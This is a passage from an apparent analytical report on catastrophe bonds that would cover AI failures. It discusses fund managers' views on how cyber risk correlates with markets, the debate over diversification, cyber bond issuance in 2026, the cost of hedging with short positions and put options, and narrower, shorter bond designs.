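| Correlated with markets | 4 | $19.5 billion | 2 |
| Lightly correlated | 2 | $10.2 billion | 2 |
| Not correlated | 2 | $10.2 billion | 1 |

Five of the eight managers had therefore traded cyber risk, including two who thought it was correlated with markets. Another manager who thought this had traded it in an earlier job.

Most of the managers who saw a link thought only an extraordinary event would move markets. They compared such an event to a huge earthquake in San Francisco or Los Angeles, a risk many of their funds already carried. They could also limit the damage by investing small sums, hedging, or choosing contracts that defined the risk clearly.

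One of the two managers who believed cyber risk was uncorrelated had still never traded it, partly because his own investors were worried. He had considered a small trial deal, but the other side withdrew it. Only one of the eight ruled out cyber risk because of correlation, and he admitted that his opinion came from "probably watching too many movies."

These are the views of eight people, who did not all mean the same thing by "correlation". They spoke before the first Rule 144A cyber bonds and the CrowdStrike outage. Several had invested only small amounts in cyber, so they had not shown that they would make it a large part of their funds.

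Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, thinks the fear of correlation is exaggerated. He estimates that the most expensive cyber event so far, the MyDoom worm of 2004, did $38 billion of damage, or $66.6 billion in 2023 dollars. That is about as much as Hurricane Ian did, and neither event moved the world's markets. This supports the managers' view that a cyber event would have to be extraordinary to cause a crash, but it is weak evidence about events that make investors doubt the future profits of a whole industry.

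The comparison with earthquakes holds only if the bond pays out much more often than the peril causes a market crash, which may not be true for AI. Suppose a cyber bond pays out once in 50 years on average, and a cyber event causes a crash once in 500 years. Nine out of ten payouts would then come without a crash. But if a bond covered the failure of a widely used AI model, the event that triggered it might often also make AI shares fall. A manager who accepted cyber risk because a cyber event was so unlikely to cause a crash would have to reconsider that reasoning for AI.

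### Diversifying the fund or its investors

AXA IM Alts' *A more diverse ILS landscape* warns that new perils could bring "false diversification". A large terrorist attack would probably affect financial markets, and a large cyberattack could lower share prices across whole sectors. A fund that added these perils would hold a wider mix of insurance risks, but its investors' overall portfolios might become less diverse. AXA IM Alts also finds man-made perils harder to model and doubts that their extra return is always worth the risk. It prefers to spread its money across more places.

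Man Group argued in July 2025 that cyber could become the cat bond market's third major peril, after US wind and earthquakes. Cyber insurance premiums had risen from $3.9 billion in 2017 to an estimated $15.3 billion in 2024, and were forecast to more than double by 2030. Insurers that carry so much of one risk will want to pass some of it on. Man Group also valued cyber because it is unrelated to the other perils. It acknowledged that the record was short, that investors would need time to trust the models, and that some funds did not hold cyber risk.

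Both firms could be right, because much of Man Group's argument concerns the mix of perils inside a cat bond fund, while AXA IM Alts considers everything else the fund's investors own. Suppose a fund holds only hurricane bonds and would lose 30% of its value in a terrible season. If the manager moves a tenth of the money into AI bonds, the fund would lose 27% in the same season. But it could now also lose 10% from an AI failure, perhaps just as shares are falling. The change makes the fund itself safer, but it gives a pension fund that also owns a lot of shares a new way to lose on both at once.

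The disagreement therefore depends on whose portfolio the manager is trying to protect. For an investor who wants uncorrelated returns, AXA IM Alts has the better argument. Its alternative is hard to carry out, though, because few bonds from other places are available. North American perils account for about nine tenths of new bonds, and Man Group points out that demand for some other types of cover, such as New Zealand earthquake cover, is naturally small. Both firms also sell cat bond funds, so neither is a neutral judge of what such funds should hold.

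In July 2026 Man Group was still confident in cyber bonds because it thought their high loss thresholds would protect them from AI-driven attacks. For example, investors in Swiss Re's 2023 Matterhorn Re bond would have started to lose money only if a single event had cost cyber insurers $9 billion, and would have lost everything at $11.5 billion. The highest estimate for November's Microsoft 365 outage is about $1 billion. A threshold as high as Matterhorn Re's excludes most attacks, but not those most likely to disturb the stock market.

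Investors in cyber bonds may already carry some AI risk without having chosen it. Brittany Baker of CyberCube told Artemis that AI could create new perils that cyber policies cover unintentionally. Seven of the nine cyber bonds that Johansmeyer lists from 2023 and early 2024 had triggers based on the sponsor's own losses. If the sponsor of such a bond pays cyber claims for an AI failure, those claims could count towards the trigger unless the bond's contract excludes them.

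### A quiet year for cyber bonds

When Baker spoke to Artemis in September 2026, no Rule 144A cyber bond had been issued since December 2025. The only cyber cat bond that year was Cumulus Re, a private placement that the reinsurer Hannover Re had renewed to cover cloud outages. Baker blamed a lack of sponsors rather than buyers. Reinsurance was cheap, and cyber was still a small part of the risk at many insurers and reinsurers, so they dealt with larger problems first. She thought some investors were adding cyber to their mandates so that they could buy quickly when bonds returned.

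Beazley ended the gap on 23 November, when it began marketing its fifth Rule 144A cyber bond. The same day, Evans (2026) reported in *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026* that sales of all Rule 144A cat bonds were heading for an annual record. Cyber bonds had therefore been scarce in a year when investors were buying more cat bonds than ever, which supports Baker's view that sponsors were holding the market back.

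Cheap reinsurance would be less of an obstacle for an AI developer that wanted to sponsor a bond, because insurers offer so little cover for AI catastrophes. It could still discourage an insurer from sponsoring one, because an insurer that can include AI claims in a cheap cyber reinsurance contract has little reason to pay bond investors a high spread for the same protection.

Investors also took on cyber risk in other ways during the year. In August the broker Lockton Re arranged what it believes is the first industry-loss warranty to cover both property catastrophes and cyber risk (Evans, 2026, *Lockton Re executes ILW covering property cat and cyber risks*). The payout on an industry-loss warranty depends on the losses of the whole insurance industry. Evans (2026), in *MembersCap launches cat bond fund*, names the investment manager MembersCap as the only investor behind a contract of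 this kind.

Beazley was building its own cyber ILS fund, according to *Beazley's investment in Bermuda and cyber ILS fund build-out proceeding at pace* (Evans, 2026). Investors in a cyber fund know they are taking cyber risk, whereas a pension fund invested in a general ILS fund may not notice when the manager adds it. A dedicated AI fund would likewise let investors choose whether to take AI risk. AI failures would be just as likely to coincide with a market crash, but the decision would rest with investors, who can see all their other holdings.

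### Betting against technology shares

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could earn interest from an AI bond while betting against technology shares. If an AI failure wiped out the bond and made the shares fall, the gain on the bet would offset the loss on the bond. They do not work out what this would cost.

The simplest way to bet against shares is to short them, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Suppose an investor holds a $100 million AI bond and expects AI shares to fall by 30% if the bond is triggered. To gain $100 million from that fall, the investor must short $333 million of shares. If the shares instead rise by 10% in a year, the short position loses $33 million, while the bond brings in $12 million at a 12% spread.

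At 4% interest, the investor can earn about $13 million on the money from selling the borrowed shares, which reduces the loss to $20 million. Even if the shares return only 8%, the hedge costs a little over $13 million after interest, more than the whole spread. The investor would also need cash to cover losses on the short position along the way, and could not use the principal because the vehicle holds it as collateral.

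The hedge would make the investor's returns much more volatile. If AI shares have a volatility of 30%, a $333 million short position typically gains or loses about $100 million a year. The bond has a 2% chance of total loss each year, which gives it a standard deviation of only $14 million. The investor would add a risk about seven times as large as the bond's to protect against an event expected about once in 50 years.

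A smaller hedge costs less but covers less of the loss. If the investor shorts only $100 million of AI shares and they rise by 10%, the loss is $10 million, or $6 million after interest, which leaves half of the spread. But if the bond is triggered and the shares fall by 30%, the hedge recovers only $30 million of the $100 million loss.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when they fall. An investor who hedges by buying put options can lose no more on the hedge than their purchase price. The table gives rough estimates, from the standard Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, of the price of one-year put options that would pay $100 million if AI shares ended the year 30% lower. It assumes an interest rate of 4% and no dividends.

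| Price at which the investor can sell | Value of shares covered | Cost at 20% volatility | Cost at 30% volatility | Cost at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | $333 million | $20 million | $33 million | $46 million |
| 10% below today's price | $500 million | $13 million | $28 million | $45 million |
| 20% below today's price | $1 billion | $8 million | $27 million | $53 million |

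Only one of the nine combinations costs less than the bond's $12 million spread, and it is probably unrealistic because AI shares tend to be more volatile than the overall market and sellers usually charge extra for options that pay only after a large fall. The investor could reduce the $27 million cost to about $17 million by giving up gains from falls beyond 30%, but that still exceeds the spread.

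Options are so expensive because they pay out after any large fall in AI shares, whether the cause is an AI failure, higher interest rates or disappointing profits. An investor who wants protection only against an AI failure, which is rare, has to pay for protection against the other causes too. The extra protection is less wasteful for an investor who already wanted insurance against a fall in technology shares.

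The hedge can also fail when the investor needs it. The next table shows the one-year gain or loss on the $100 million bond alone, with the $333 million short position, and with the $28 million of options from the middle row. It leaves out interest and assumes any AI failure happens at the end of the year, after the investor has received the full spread.

| What happens | Bond alone | Bond and short position | Bond and put options |
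|---|---|---|---|
| No failure, AI shares rise 10% | +$12 million | −$21 million | −$16 million |
| Failure, AI shares fall 30% | −$88 million | +$12 million | −$16 million |
| Failure, AI shares unchanged | −$88 million | −$88 million | −$116 million |
| Failure, AI shares rise 10% | −$88 million | −$121 million | −$116 million |
| No failure, AI shares fall 30% | +$12 million | +$112 million | +$84 million |

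With the options, the investor loses $16 million in each of the first two cases. The hedge works when the failure brings down AI shares, but it turns an investment with a good income into one that loses money in a typical year.

If the bond pays out and the shares do not fall, the investor loses the principal and gets nothing from the hedge. This could easily happen with a bond covering one developer's liability. Google and Meta, for example, earn most of their money from advertising, so a court award large enough to use up a $100 million bond might barely affect their shares. A hedge that pays when AI shares fall therefore suits a bond covering the failure of a widely used model much better than one covering a single company's lawsuits.

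Many likely buyers could not use the hedge anyway. Specialist ILS managers have little reason to trade technology shares, and European rules stop UCITS funds from shorting shares directly, though derivatives can have a similar effect. A pension fund could sell some of the AI shares it already owns, which avoids borrowing. But if the shares return 8% on average and safe assets return 4%, a fund that moved $333 million from the shares into safe assets would give up the same $13 million a year.

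The bond would be more useful to a hedge fund that already wanted to bet against AI shares. Such bets are expensive to maintain while prices keep rising, and the bond's spread would cover part of that cost. Most other investors would find it simpler to leave the bond to those who own few shares, who would ask for less extra spread to cover the risk of the bond losing money when shares fall.

### Smaller, shorter and narrower bonds

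Investors can most easily make an AI bond bearable by keeping their holdings small. If every UCITS cat bond fund put 2% of its assets into AI bonds, they would buy about $436 million, within the range Reti and Weil suggest for the first bonds. No fund would lose more than 2% of its assets, even if all the bonds failed at once. But small holdings could not easily support the $3 billion to $5 billion market Reti and Weil hope for, which would be about 4% to 7% of today's cat bond market. Some funds would refuse to buy, so the others would need to hold more.

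A one-year term would let investors reconsider the risk before AI systems had changed too much. It would also lower the chance of losing everything before the bond matures, which at 2% a year reaches almost 6% over three years. However, the developer would have to find new buyers every year, and might find none after a near miss. It would also pay selling fees more often. If lawyers, modellers and brokers charge $1 million for each sale, that adds one percentage point to the yearly cost of a $100 million one-year bond, but only a third of a point to that of a three-year bond.

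Beazley makes renewal easier by staggering its bonds. The one it launched in late 2025 provides cover until the end of 2028, and Artemis reports that Beazley has arranged for its bonds to come up for renewal in January of different years. An AI developer with three bonds could likewise replace one each year, so that if it struggled to sell a new bond one year, it would still have cover from the other two.

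A short term helps investors only if the contract also settles quickly. Artemis' *Leadenhall cautious on ILS expansion into longer tailed & casualty risks* reports that Luca Albertini considers slow-settling insurance risks, such as legal liability, difficult to pass to the capital markets. A one-year bond for a developer's liability could still trap collateral for years while a court decided who was to blame.

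Covering AI and an unrelated peril in one contract would weaken the contract's correlation with the market. Suppose a contract has a 2% yearly chance of paying out for a hurricane and a 1% chance of paying out for an AI failure. If half of the AI failures coincide with a market crash, only about a sixth of the contract's payouts would. But investors could get much the same mix by buying two separate bonds, which would make it easier to see how much AI risk they held.

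Pain recommends contracts that cover specific catastrophic scenarios, or that separate different cyber perils, so that investors can choose the risks they understand. Cumulus Re, Hannover Re's cloud outage bond, is a good example. The Geneva Association, the insurance research body that published Pain's report, lists the 2024 version as a one-year bond whose payout depended on how long a major American cloud provider's regions were out of service. An AI bond could similarly pay if a named model was unavailable for five days. Investors would not have to wait for a court ruling or wonder which other harms the contract might cover.

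A bond with a narrow trigger can still be correlated with the stock market. If a bond paid out only when every leading AI model went offline for a month, its trigger would be very clear, but shares would be unlikely to hold steady that month. The failure of one named model would probably disturb markets less, especially if customers could switch to another. But a bond tied to that failure would give the sponsor less protection, because it would not pay out if the model stayed online and gave dangerously wrong answers. Cumulus Re was small, providing $13.75 million of cover in 2024, about a seventh of what Reti and Weil have in mind for a single developer.
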